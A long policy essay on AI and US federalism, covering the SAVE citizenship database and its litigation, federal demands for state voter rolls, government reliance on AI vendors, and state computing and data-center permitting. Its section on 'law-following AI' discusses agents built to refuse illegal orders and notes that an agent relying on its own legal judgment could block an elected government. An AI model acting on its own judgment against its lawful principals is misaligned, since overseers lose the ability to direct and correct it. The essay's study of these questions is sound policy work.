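Congress created the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program, or SAVE, in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. For nearly four decades it mainly searched the immigration records now held by the Department of Homeland Security. According to *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), an official generally needed a person's immigration number, could ask about only one person at a time, and ordinarily could not verify the citizenship of anyone born in the United States.

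In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security to give election officials a way to check voters' citizenship, and told the Social Security Administration to make its records available for these checks. By May, officials could search the department's SAVE system by Social Security number and upload long lists of people. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026) explains how a search works. Software compares each name, birth date and number with Social Security records, which also indicate whether the person is a citizen and whether the person has died. If these records do not confirm that the person is a citizen and alive, and an immigration number is available, the software searches 16 more national systems. An analyst reviews the cases that remain. If the analyst cannot confirm citizenship either,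 SAVE tells the state to ask the voter for proof.

The process the government described to the Supreme Court used ordinary database matching followed by human review, and no AI. The important changes were the new link to Social Security records and the ability to search in bulk. The updated system handled more than a million requests a day.

SAVE searches several agencies' databases rather than a single national file, but each search adds to what Homeland Security holds. The department creates a record of every person checked and keeps it for ten years. If a state submits only part of a Social Security number and the search finds a match, the department receives the full number. States had run at least 67 million voter registrations through the system by September 2026, according to PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026).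 If few were checked twice, that is a little under a third of the country's registrations.

States chose whether to use SAVE. Florida, Indiana, Iowa, Ohio and Texas sued the national government in 2024 and 2025 to get a better version, because the old one could not answer most of their requests. They wanted national data to carry out their own duty to keep accurate voter rolls.

### Errors and the government's defense

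The main source of error is the Social Security data on citizenship. Immigrants who become citizens after getting a Social Security number do not have to tell the agency, so its records may still list them as noncitizens. Homeland Security had warned that this could produce "incomplete or false results". One Virginia voter in the lawsuit over SAVE tried and failed to correct the record before the November 2025 election.

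Officials in Travis County, Texas, investigated 97 voters whom SAVE had flagged as apparent noncitizens and found that at least 10 percent, and probably up to 21 percent (roughly 10 to 20 people), were citizens. The error rate among everyone scanned would be far lower, because SAVE confirms most people's citizenship. Even so, if SAVE flagged 2 of every 10,000 registrations and Travis County's results were typical, the 67 million scans would have produced 13,400 flags, about 1,300 to 2,800 of them on citizens. One county's results may not be typical, and they do not show how many noncitizens SAVE missed.

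As the government points out, SAVE reports only that national records cannot confirm someone's citizenship. It never declares anyone a noncitizen, and the state decides what to do. But states use the system because they intend to act on the results. Texas officials demanded proof from citizens whom the records had misclassified and canceled some of their registrations.

The government's better argument is that a 1996 law requires it to answer states' questions about citizenship. The government says its old system often could not answer them, because states frequently lack immigration numbers and people born in the country have none. The dispute is over whether this duty overrides laws that keep Social Security records confidential.

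### The ruling of June 22 and the appeals

The League of Women Voters, a privacy group and several voters sued in September 2025. On June 22, 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan in Washington ruled for them and set aside the new version of SAVE. She found that Homeland Security lacked authority to create it, that it violated the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act, and that the agencies had adopted it without adequate reasons.

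Fifteen days later, a federal judge in Florida ordered the department to restore the new features for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio, which had settled their lawsuit in exchange for those features. For most of the summer, only those four states could use the restored searches.

On September 4 the appeals court refused, two to one, to suspend Sooknanan's ruling, largely because the government had raised its central arguments about the Social Security Act only after losing. Judge Katsas, who dissented, thought the new system was probably legal. The Supreme Court then suspended the ruling on September 25, with three justices dissenting. The docket in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) shows that the suspension lasts until the appeals end, so states can use the new SAVE in the meantime. The suspension came too late to have much effect on the November election,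 because national law stops most states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before an election.

### The demand for the voter rolls

SAVE checks only the people whose names an agency submits, but the Justice Department wanted the states' complete voter rolls. Starting in May 2025, it asked at least 48 states and Washington, D.C., for unredacted copies, including driver's license numbers and partial Social Security numbers, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *United States v. Evans* (2026). By October 2026 the count was 49 states, Rivas (2026) reported in *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ's nationwide voter roll crusade* for Democracy Docket, a news site that supports voting-rights litigation.

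At least 18 states, including Texas, Indiana and Wyoming, handed over their voter files. The department gave voter data to Homeland Security to run through SAVE, and arranged to share state files with the investigative arm of the immigration enforcement agency. Participating states agreed to remove voters the department flagged within 45 days and then submit an updated file, which would have kept the national copy current. By agreeing to these removals, states also gave the federal government much of the control over who stayed on the rolls. In its complaint against the program, the voting-rights group Common Cause (2026) called this an attempt to "federalize" work that the Constitution and national laws leave to the states.

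Many states refused, including some with Republican leaders, and the department sued 30 of them and Washington, D.C., according to CBS News' *The Trump administration has filed 31 lawsuits seeking states' voter data* (2026). It relied partly on the Civil Rights Act of 1960, in which Congress gave the Justice Department access to voting records so it could investigate southern registrars who kept Black citizens from voting. National access to a state's files can therefore protect voters from their state as well as help remove them from the rolls.

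By July 1, 2026, twelve courts, including a federal appeals court in Michigan's case, had rejected the department's suits against states, according to the plaintiffs' *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026). A Trump-appointed judge ruled for Maryland. By August, 21 judges had ruled against the department's requests (NOTUS's *D.C. Wins Fight Against Trump Administration Over Voter Rolls*).

Those victories did not help voters in states that had cooperated. Common Cause and several individual voters had sued over the whole program, and on October 9 Sooknanan vacated it. The judge held that none of the voting laws the department cited authorized the program, and that the department had not adequately considered the risk of misidentifying citizens. The ruling also stopped the department from using files in the program that states had given voluntarily. States could still check their own voters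 through SAVE.

The department appealed on October 16 and asked to keep the program running in the meantime. It argued that its letters were only requests, since many states had said no. Sooknanan refused on November 2 in *Common Cause v. U.S. Department of Justice* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). The letters had said the attorney general was "demanding" the lists, and the department had sued each state that did not comply.

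The states that refused kept their leverage, at least while the courts considered the matter, but residents of the states that complied had to rely on national law and a private lawsuit. The plaintiffs had asked for all the collected data to be deleted, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Common Cause v. Department of Justice* (2026), but Rivas describes only a ban on using it for the program. If the department keeps its copies and wins the appeal, it can resume searching them without again asking the states that supplied them.

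The administration also has a plan that does not depend on the states' files. A 2026 executive order directs Homeland Security to create a "State Citizenship List" for each state and send it to that state. Lower-court judges had blocked the order, but in August the U.S. Supreme Court let it proceed during an appeal. The Court wrote in *Trump v. California* (2026) that the order "neither requires nor forbids anything of anyone outside the Executive Branch". The rule against commandeering gives states little protection because the order does not require them to do anything.

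### What AI could add

If states refuse to provide their files, the national government could use AI to estimate from commercial data who lives in a state and who is probably a citizen. But such estimates can be very unreliable when the people sought are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 registered voters is not a citizen, and a model detects 99 percent of noncitizens while wrongly flagging 0.5 percent of citizens. Among a million voters, it would correctly flag 990 noncitizens and wrongly flag about 5,000 citizens, so about five in six flags would be wrong.

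A government would still need good official records to get accurate results, so the states' files would keep some of their value. But it would need those records much less if it were looking for an excuse to challenge voters.

### When governments rent the same models

States could also lose independence through the AI they buy for their own work. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares thirty cases of government AI. National agencies mostly used it for surveillance, enforcement and oversight, cities used it mostly for services, and states did some of both. The cases are not a representative sample, so the pattern may not hold generally. Dedyaev also points out that governments rely heavily on private vendors, which makes their systems harder to audit.

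If all fifty states rented their AI systems from the same three companies, a fault at one company could affect a third of the states, along with national agencies, whereas a fault in a system used by only one state would affect only that state. A similar failure happened with ordinary software on July 19, 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at emergency call centers and state license offices.

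A change to an AI model could be harder to notice than a crash because the system would keep running. A supplier might update the model that a benefits office uses to review applications, and the office might start questioning more of them even though no official had changed the policy. Other offices using the same model would also question more applications.

Contract terms can spread in a similar way. In July 2025 Trump ordered national agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". A supplier could make a separate version for the national government, but if that cost too much, it might apply the same standards to the version it rents to states. This would resemble the California effect, with the national government as the customer too large to lose. States could object to the supplier or look for another, but they would have no national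 law to challenge in court.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

The national government can also order a supplier to withdraw its models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using one of the models, Claude Fable 5. But an online service that cannot check every user's nationality can obey such a ban only by blocking everyone, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the administration revoked the public's access.

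Any state or city office using those models would have lost them too. No state or local agency appears to have reported disrupted services, and serious disruption was unlikely because Fable was new and offices could switch to Anthropic's older models or another company's. A longer withdrawal, after agencies had built their daily work around one model, would do much more harm.

Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations that the national government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". Under such an arrangement, a state would need the national government's approval to use the newest model, even to prepare a lawsuit against that government.

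The administration had not formally created a licensing system. Its June executive order called for a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the order's statement that it did not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". An analysis in Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any mandatory system without statutory support.

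But courts can do little if companies comply without suing. A developer loses sales while it waits for approval, and may reasonably prefer a short delay to a long lawsuit against a government that can also deny it contracts. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), so outsiders cannot check whether officials apply the same rules to every company.

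A national power to stop dangerous releases still has a good justification. A model that helps people attack computer networks threatens every state, and no single state can keep it off the internet. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models. The critic also calls the withdrawal arbitrary and suspects that the administration was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use of its models. That suspicion is unproven, but it is hard to rule out because the criteria are secret.

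### Corporate concentration and national control

An order to a few companies can reach most users because few organizations own enough compute to train leading models. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues examined about 500 large systems and found that companies owned 80 percent of their combined computing power, up from 40 percent in 2019. The United States had about 75 percent of the total and China 15 percent. The largest system, owned by xAI, had 200,000 AI chips. The most powerful government system, El Capitan at a national laboratory in California, had about 22 percent of the xAI system's performance. These figures are from early 2025 and cover perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the world's large AI systems. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have since paid for much of the new construction.

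This corporate concentration differs from national control because a company that owns its data centers can refuse a president's request, sue, or lobby Congress. Anthropic, for example, resisted the administration over military uses. Large companies might help restrain a national government, as states can. But their managers answer to shareholders instead of voters, and may cooperate with a president when that is more profitable.

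The national government could gain control without owning data centers if companies needed its permission to sell their products. The James Madison Institute, a free-market policy group in Florida, warns that an administration with this power could demand reasonable concessions at first and restrictions on speech later. A president could also use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' for national defense. If officials applied it to data centers, states that rent computing power might have to wait.

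The national government could also gain control over AI suppliers by owning part of them. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel but agreed not to take a board seat. A similar stake in an AI developer would give officials much more direct control if it came with voting rights and a say over who could use the developer's models.

States can protect themselves somewhat by buying from several suppliers, testing updates before using them, and requiring notice of changes. None of this would help if a national order covered every supplier. A state would then need a model it could run on computers it controls.

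## National dependence on state and local officials, and what AI could replace

A national government with every state's records and the best AI models would still need people to interview applicants, open polling places and make arrests. In the United States, most of the people who do this work are employed by state and local governments. *Annual Survey of Public Employment & Payroll Summary Report* (Isaac, Jacobson and colleagues, 2026) counted 20.3 million state and local employees in March 2025. The national government had 2,035,344 civilian employees in January 2026, 12 percent fewer than in September 2024, according to Fox Business' *Numbers show how much Trump has slashed government workforce*. That figure comes from the government's personnel office, whose counts exclude the military and the Postal Service (Federal News Network, *How the Trump administration's workforce cuts stack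 up against federal employment history*, 2025).

The ten-to-one ratio overstates how much the national government depends on the states. About 11.4 million state and local employees work in education, and few national policies would stop if they refused to help. Excluding them, the ratio is a little over four to one, and many of the remaining employees run hospitals, roads and parks for their own communities. The dependence is easier to see in particular programs.

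States decide who qualifies for Medicaid under national rules, enroll those people and pay their doctors. The main food aid program, often called food stamps, helped about 42 million people a month in 2025. The national government pays for the food, but state workers (county workers in ten states) interview applicants and check their incomes.

Police departments and related offices employ about a million people, nine in ten of whom work in local government. National agencies had roughly 137,000 full-time officers with the power to arrest in 2020, many of whom worked at borders and in prisons. Thousands of county and town offices run elections with the help of several hundred thousand temporary poll workers, and no national agency has the staff to replace them.

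### Why a state that does the work can resist

In 2009, Bulman-Pozen and Gerken gave three reasons why resistance from inside a national program, which they called "uncooperative federalism", can succeed. One is the dependence that Kramer had described. National officials often lack the staff to run a program themselves, so a state can defy their threat to take it over. The threat weakens further as state workers gain experience that nobody in Washington has.

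State officials also learn how to influence a system by working in it every day. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken cite research on French mayors, who have less legal independence than American mayors but more influence over national policy, partly because they deal with national ministries constantly. Finally, state officials answer to their own voters as well as to the national government, and those voters may dislike a national policy and reward them for obstructing it.

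California's limits on car exhaust show how this can work. Congress gave California special authority to ask for permission to set stricter limits than the national ones, and other states may copy those limits. In 2002 California passed a law to limit greenhouse gases from cars. By the time President George W. Bush's administration refused permission in 2007, more than a dozen states had decided to follow California. Carmakers faced two sets of rules, and in May 2009 President Obama announced a single national standard close to California's. In a post on Balkinization (2009), Gerken credited the state's success to its "subsidiary role" in a national scheme, not to any independent power to regulate.

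Congress can take away a role it has created, as it did with several of California's vehicle rules in 2025. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken accept that a servant's power lasts only while the national government chooses not to eliminate it. They also argue that courts should be readier to let Congress commandeer state officials, because a state that has to do the work can fight the policy from within. That argument assumes the national government will keep needing the state. If software could take over the work, a state that had given up its right to refuse might soon lose its influence too.

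### Presidential control and its limits

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that AI will remove the practical limits on a president's control of the national government's own staff. He describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the presidency. Four widen what a president can do: security emergencies that never quite end, automatic enforcement of every law, government messaging on a huge scale, and secret military systems that act too fast for anyone to oversee. The fifth is control over how the executive branch uses these powers.

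Rozenshtein's argument about control starts from the fact that presidents have less control over the executive branch in practice than in law. The Supreme Court has increasingly accepted that the Constitution puts the whole branch under the president. But one person cannot follow the work of nearly three million employees. They may delay an order, misread it or never find out what the president wants. Rozenshtein quotes President Harry Truman's prediction that his successor, General Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office and say "Do this! Do that!", and nothing would happen.

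AI could close the gap in two steps. First, software can read what employees write and look for signs of disloyalty. In early 2025, Trump's cost-cutting office, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), used a language model to sort employees' replies to a mass email about leaving their jobs. Second, a model trained on the president's speeches and orders could check every memo against the president's likely opinion, even on subjects the president has never thought about, such as wetlands permits or organic labels. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, expects a bigger change from sending information up to a single model that advises the president. Both uses of AI assume the president can see employees' work and has a legal right to direct it.

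Neither is generally true of state employees, so much of the argument does not carry over to them.

| What a president needs | National employees | State and local employees |
|---|---|---|
| A right to give orders | The president directs them | The president cannot order them to run national programs |
| A view of their work | National email and files | What the state shares or a grant requires |
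| A penalty for refusal | Dismissal | Lawsuits and lost grants |
| A substitute for them | Software, where it can do the job | Software, if national law lets national agencies do the job |

The last row matters most for the states, because a president who cannot command or dismiss a county caseworker may still be able to do without one. Rozenshtein imagines a single system that identifies every person who has overstayed a visa and tells immigration officers whom to arrest. Such a system would reduce the need for local police to report people. But it would also produce far more names than the officers could pursue, so the national government might need local police and jails more than before.

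Congress could also require states to use a national system as a condition of Medicaid funding, within the limits the Supreme Court set in 2012. State workers would keep their jobs, but software written to national specifications would make the choices that now give them room to resist. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, call AI a "centralizing technology" because data centers and model files are easier to control than the skills of millions of people. State caseworkers' experience is one such skill, and a model trained on their past decisions might reproduce much of it.

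### How productive national staff would have to become

A simple model (the author's own, not one from the literature) shows what replacing the states would take. Let *s* be the share of a program's work that states do. National staff do the remaining 1 − *s*. If every state withdraws and the national government hires nobody, its staff must do all the work, so their productivity has to rise to

1 / (1 − *s*)

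times its old level. If states do 80 percent of the work, national staff must become five times as productive.

Now let *p* be the share of the program's work that software cannot do. Even if software does everything else instantly and at no cost, people still have to spend as long as before on that share, so productivity can rise at most 1/*p* times. (Computer engineers know this ceiling as Amdahl's law.) National staff therefore cannot replace the states when

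*p* > 1 − *s*

States can still stop a national program by withdrawing from it if the work that people must do by hand is more than the national staff can handle. Suppose states do 80 percent of the work, so that national staff would have to become five times as productive to replace them. If a third of the program consists of home visits and other tasks that need a person, AI can make the staff at most three times as productive, which is too little. If only a tenth does, the limit is ten times, and the states' withdrawal might not stop the program.

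| Share of work states do | Productivity national staff need | States can stop the program if people must do more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | 50 percent of the work |
| 80 percent | 5 times | 20 percent of the work |
| 95 percent | 20 times | 5 percent of the work |

If the national government doubles its staff in the 80 percent case, each person needs to be only 2.5 times as productive, rather than 5 times, and the figure in the last column rises to 40 percent. If it cuts staff by 12 percent, the required productivity rises to about 5.7 times.

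In the model, every hour of work is interchangeable, although a good programmer cannot necessarily inspect a nursing home. The model also covers only whether a state can make a policy fail. A state that cannot may still delay the policy or make it more expensive while the national government builds a replacement.

### Evidence on the two quantities

A single figure for *s* would mean little, because states do nearly all the work of enrolling people in Medicaid and almost none of the work of paying Social Security pensions. The evidence on what software can replace is also uneven, because the largest gains come from narrow tasks.

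Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, a military video-analysis system that lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. A hundredfold gain on one task can still raise productivity in a whole job by far less than the model requires. If video analysis took 60 percent of an office's time and became a hundred times faster, the office would be only about two and a half times as productive, because its other work would take as long as before.

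Reported gains in ordinary office work are much smaller. In October 2026, a State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saves each user about two hours a week (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). In a 40-hour week, that makes a worker about 5 percent more productive, while a fivefold gain would mean finishing the week's work in eight hours.

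That chatbot is a poor guide to what the technology can do. By late 2026, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, were already building large pieces of software. But software is easier to check than a decision on a disability claim, because a computer can test whether a program runs and no quick test shows whether an office judged the claim correctly. National agencies have also been slow to use the AI that already exists. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter wrote in May 2026 that the best AI systems had yet to transform how the executive branch works.

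The national government's list of its AI uses supports this. The list for 2025 contained 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, and agencies rated 445 of them "high-impact", according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Only 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), and FedScoop found that agencies had retired about 9 percent of the uses listed. Common uses included summarizing text, finding patterns in data and answering questions. An entry may be a chatbot for thousands of people or a small experiment, so the total does not measure how much work AI does.

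The list also omits the uses that matter most for a conflict with the states. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report their uses, and other agencies can leave out those related to national security. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, agencies describe their systems inconsistently, and the list does not cover DOGE's efforts. The FBI doubled its reported uses in 2025, while parts of the Justice Department had not finished their required risk assessments, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

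Staff cuts may push agencies to automate before the software is ready. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) found that about 2,600 of the examiners who decide veterans' disability claims had left since January 2025 and the government had hired 19. Rudolf Rojas, a technology manager at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that having a person supervise each AI task was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with very limited access to the department's systems. At the same event, a senior adviser at the border agency argued instead for keeping people involved.

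The cuts have mostly spared the Department of Homeland Security, the agency with which Democratic states are most often in conflict. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that staff numbers at 22 large agencies fell by more than 11 percent between December 2024 and January 2026. The Education Department lost over 45 percent of its staff, while Homeland Security lost only about 1 percent. But hiring officers quickly has its own difficulties. Haddad reports that three in ten of the immigration enforcement agency's new officers had left by August 2026.

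### When the national government took over state work

Congress moved some cash aid from state to national administration long before modern AI. In January 1974 the Social Security Administration took over payments to about three million poor people who were elderly, blind or disabled. The agency already had computers, local offices and records of people's earnings.

The Affordable Care Act is a more recent example. It let each state build an online market for health insurance and required the national government to build one for any state that refused. Many Republican states refused, partly in protest at the law, and 36 states relied on the national website, HealthCare.gov, in its first year. The site barely worked when it opened in October 2013, but by the following April more than five million people had chosen plans through it. The states' refusal slowed the policy and made it more expensive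 but did not stop it.

In both cases most of the work was checking information and moving money, so *p* was low, and Congress had given national officials the legal power to do it. Medicaid's core work is also checking incomes and making payments. Nothing comparable has happened in policing or elections.

Automation has also gone badly wrong in benefits work. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan let a computer system accuse people of unemployment fraud, often without human review, and took money from their wages and tax refunds. The state later checked about 22,000 of these accusations and found that 93 percent were wrong. Australia's national government, which pays welfare benefits directly, used averaged tax data to demand more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people before conceding in 2019 that the method was unlawful. Neither system used modern AI, and a current model might have flagged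 that a yearly average is a poor guide to what someone earned in a particular fortnight. But the worst failure in both cases was that officials removed the people who would have checked the results.

### What software cannot easily take from the states

Some work needs a person in a particular place. The border agency's facial recognition system has checked more than 540 million travelers, by Dedyaev's figures, and people step in mainly when it fails or someone appeals. But it works because travelers have to pass through a national checkpoint. The crackdown in Minneapolis took so many officers because residents there don't have to pass through one. Machines that could do those officers' work, or replace soldiers, are further away than software that can process a form.

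Local knowledge is harder to assess. In 2007 Indiana began replacing caseworkers who knew particular families with call centers and online applications run by a contractor. Documents went missing, people were denied benefits for "failure to cooperate", and nobody was responsible for a case from start to finish. The governor canceled the contract in 2009. An AI agent could keep track of every document and conversation in a case, which would fix much of what went wrong in Indiana. But it would still lack the information that an employer's payroll records are unreliable unless someone had told the agent or written that down.

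Other state powers depend on legal authority, not productivity. Only a state can bring charges under its own criminal law or certify its choice of presidential electors. Even perfect vote-counting software would not give a national agency the ballots or the authority to declare a winner. A president who wanted to replace the states in Medicaid would need Congress to change the law. These limits hold as long as the president obeys the law, but Congress could remove some of them, including the states' role in Medicaid and much of their control over congressional elections.

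The risk of AI mistakes protects the states' leverage only when national officials care about those mistakes. An administration that wants to feed people will hesitate to replace experienced caseworkers with a system that wrongly rejects one applicant in ten, but one that mainly wants to spend less may count those rejections as savings. The leverage a state keeps because of a given error rate could therefore shrink when a new president takes office.

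### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If software replaces officials, it will also replace people who might have refused an illegal order. O'Keefe and colleagues list reasons why national employees refuse: the law protects them from punishment for refusing to break it, a later administration might prosecute them if they do break it, and they have consciences. They can also tell the press or Congress. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis.

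The main proposal for replacing this protection is "law-following AI", meaning agents designed to obey the law even when a user tells them to break it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea for agents that could do computer work as well as human experts. The case is even stronger for agents used in government. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that officials should verify that an agent will refuse illegal instructions before giving it any public power.

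The proposal would give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds an analogue in Spanish law, which recognizes some entities without legal personality. For example, an undivided inheritance in Spain can owe taxes. The analogue doesn't explain how an agent would know what the law requires.

Forethought lists several unsettled questions, including which laws an agent should follow and how it should judge whether an action would probably break one. Rozenshtein doubts that anyone yet knows how to teach a model what following the law means. Even a well-trained agent would need to know whose interpretation to accept. If it accepts the Justice Department's interpretation, the president's lawyers could write an opinion approving what the president ordered, a danger that O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter raise. If it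 relies on its own, a private company's training choices could stop an elected government from acting. Obeying court orders is a clearer rule, but an agent can finish thousands of actions before a judge reads the complaint.

The county attorney in Minneapolis could investigate national immigration officers under Minnesota law, and the risk of state charges gives officers a reason to be careful. That risk does not deter an AI agent, and the official who deployed it may be in another state or impossible to identify. Congress could require the national government's AI agents to keep records that state prosecutors can obtain, and to follow state criminal law wherever a human officer would have to. But a president might veto such a law because it would restrict the president's own staff.

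A narrower rule might be easier to pass. Forethought suggests that government AI should at least not help anyone undermine the constitutional order, and that agencies should log what their systems do and automatically report suspicious behavior to outside overseers. Logs would make some abuses easier to prove, because people often leave no record of why they acted.

None of these rules would help a state that objects to a lawful policy. The Supreme Court upheld the Fugitive Slave Act, so an AI agent that followed the law would have issued the warrants that some commissioners in the 1850s avoided issuing.

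## How AI could strengthen states and cities

If software can do a caseworker's job for a national agency, it can also do a lawyer's or an engineer's job for a small town. A rural county may have one part-time attorney and nobody who can check a national agency's statistics. Madison counted on state governments to notice abuses early and warn each other, which takes people with the time and training to follow what the national government is doing. AI could do much of that work at a price small governments can afford.

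### Cheaper expertise

The cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study by Roodman and Bye (2026) for the research group Epoch AI. They tracked the cheapest way to reach particular scores in mathematics, science and games of skill. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. At the average rate, an analysis that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two. The decline slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to less than fivefold two years later.

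Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. A government will probably save less than one would estimate from those scores, because it still has to pay a lawyer the same hourly rate to check an AI-drafted brief.

Some local governments have still had impressive results with AI. Old property deeds in Santa Clara County, California, contained clauses barring people by race, although courts had been unable to enforce them since 1948. A 2021 state law required counties to find and strike these clauses. In 2024, Faiz Surani and colleagues trained an open-weight model for the county and used it to search 5.2 million pages. They estimated that it saved 86,500 hours of reading, or about a minute a page, and cost less than 2 percent as much as a comparable commercial model.

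In 2025 San Francisco's city attorney used a Stanford research tool to search the city's laws for reports that officials had to write. It found about 500, and the city attorney proposed dropping or changing more than a third of them. In a Pennsylvania trial, 175 state employees estimated that ChatGPT saved them an average of 95 minutes on each day they used it. But a New York City chatbot wrongly told business owners they could legally take a share of their workers' tips.

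These projects made governments more efficient, but none of them tested whether AI helps a state resist national pressure.

### Models and computers that states control

A state that rents its AI can lose it if the national government orders the supplier to withdraw it. But a state can download the files of an open-weight model and keep using them whatever happens to the developer. It needs its own machines and staff to maintain them, and it gives up some quality. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models. A state with a room of servers could run larger and better ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, though, so a state would have to test them for hidden faults and consider whether the national government might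 ban them.

New York already has public computers that could run such models. Empire AI, a consortium of the state's research universities, has more than $500 million in public and private funding, including up to $340 million from the state, according to CNYBJ. UBNow's *Empire AI Beta, housed at UB, now fully online* (2026) reported that the consortium's second system, Beta, cost $40 million and came fully online in August 2026 with more than 300 research projects waiting for it. Beta has 288 AI chips, according to Empire AI. A larger system, Gamma, is expected to be fully operational in the first half of 2028, according to Columbia University's *Empire AI*.

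California has planned a public computing system, CalCompute, but has not built it. SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, called for the system, but that provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it, according to the advocacy group California Compute. The state's May 2026 budget revision left it out. An independent group then organized the planning consortium with the approval of the state's Government Operations Agency, according to StateScoop (2026). The consortium's report is due on January 1, 2027. In June, California negotiated a contract that lets its agencies use Anthropic's Claude at half price. *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026) reports that some of the state's public colleges are setting up their own data centers and AI products while still using commercial ones.

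| System | AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Empire AI Alpha | 104 at first | Running since 2024 |
| Empire AI Beta | 288, of a newer type | Fully online since August 2026 |
| CalCompute | None | Waiting for a plan and money |
| xAI's largest system | 200,000 in early 2025 | Running, privately owned |

The xAI system cost about $7 billion, or 175 times as much as Beta. No state is close to training a leading model, but running a finished one takes far less computing power. If each of Beta's chips could produce 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, the system could give each of 200,000 state workers about 124,000 tokens a day, roughly the length of a 300-page book. That is plenty for drafting letters and summarizing files, though AI agents working for hours could use it up quickly.

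New York's agencies could not simply take over the machine in an emergency. Researchers already use all its capacity, and Columbia University warns them that it is not certified for sensitive data such as medical records. A benefits office would need a separate, secure system for its case files.

States that cannot afford their own computers for running AI could buy AI services together. State purchasing officials already run a program, NASPO ValuePoint, in which one state negotiates a contract that others can join. A small state could then get the same terms as a large one, perhaps including notice before a model changes and a copy of the model to run locally if the service stops. But if many states used the same contract, a fault at the supplier could affect them all.

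### Local permission for data centers

AI also gives state and local governments new leverage, because they control much of the access to the land, water, electricity and permits that data centers need.

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on restricting data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). They took the restrictive side in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio towns, including Defiance, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, which is less than a tenth of what xAI's system needed. Five other Ohio towns banned data centers completely. Some of the votes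 elsewhere were only advisory.

Governors have acted too. In July 2026 New York became the first state to freeze large data centers. Governor Hochul did this by pausing environmental permits for the largest projects (Law360, *NY Gov. Signs Data Center Moratorium Executive Order*). The freeze lasts a year (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). Trump demanded that New York reverse it immediately, and Hochul refused within hours (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*).

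These decisions are a form of leverage because they can slow a national policy of rapid AI construction and make it more expensive. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that voters had other reasons for them, mainly anger over utility bills and pollution. Madison expected self-interest to drive resistance, so the votes can still count as resistance. But the voters' motive limits how a governor can use the leverage. A governor who wanted to trade permits for, say, the withdrawal of immigration officers would have to persuade residents to accept a data center they had just voted against.

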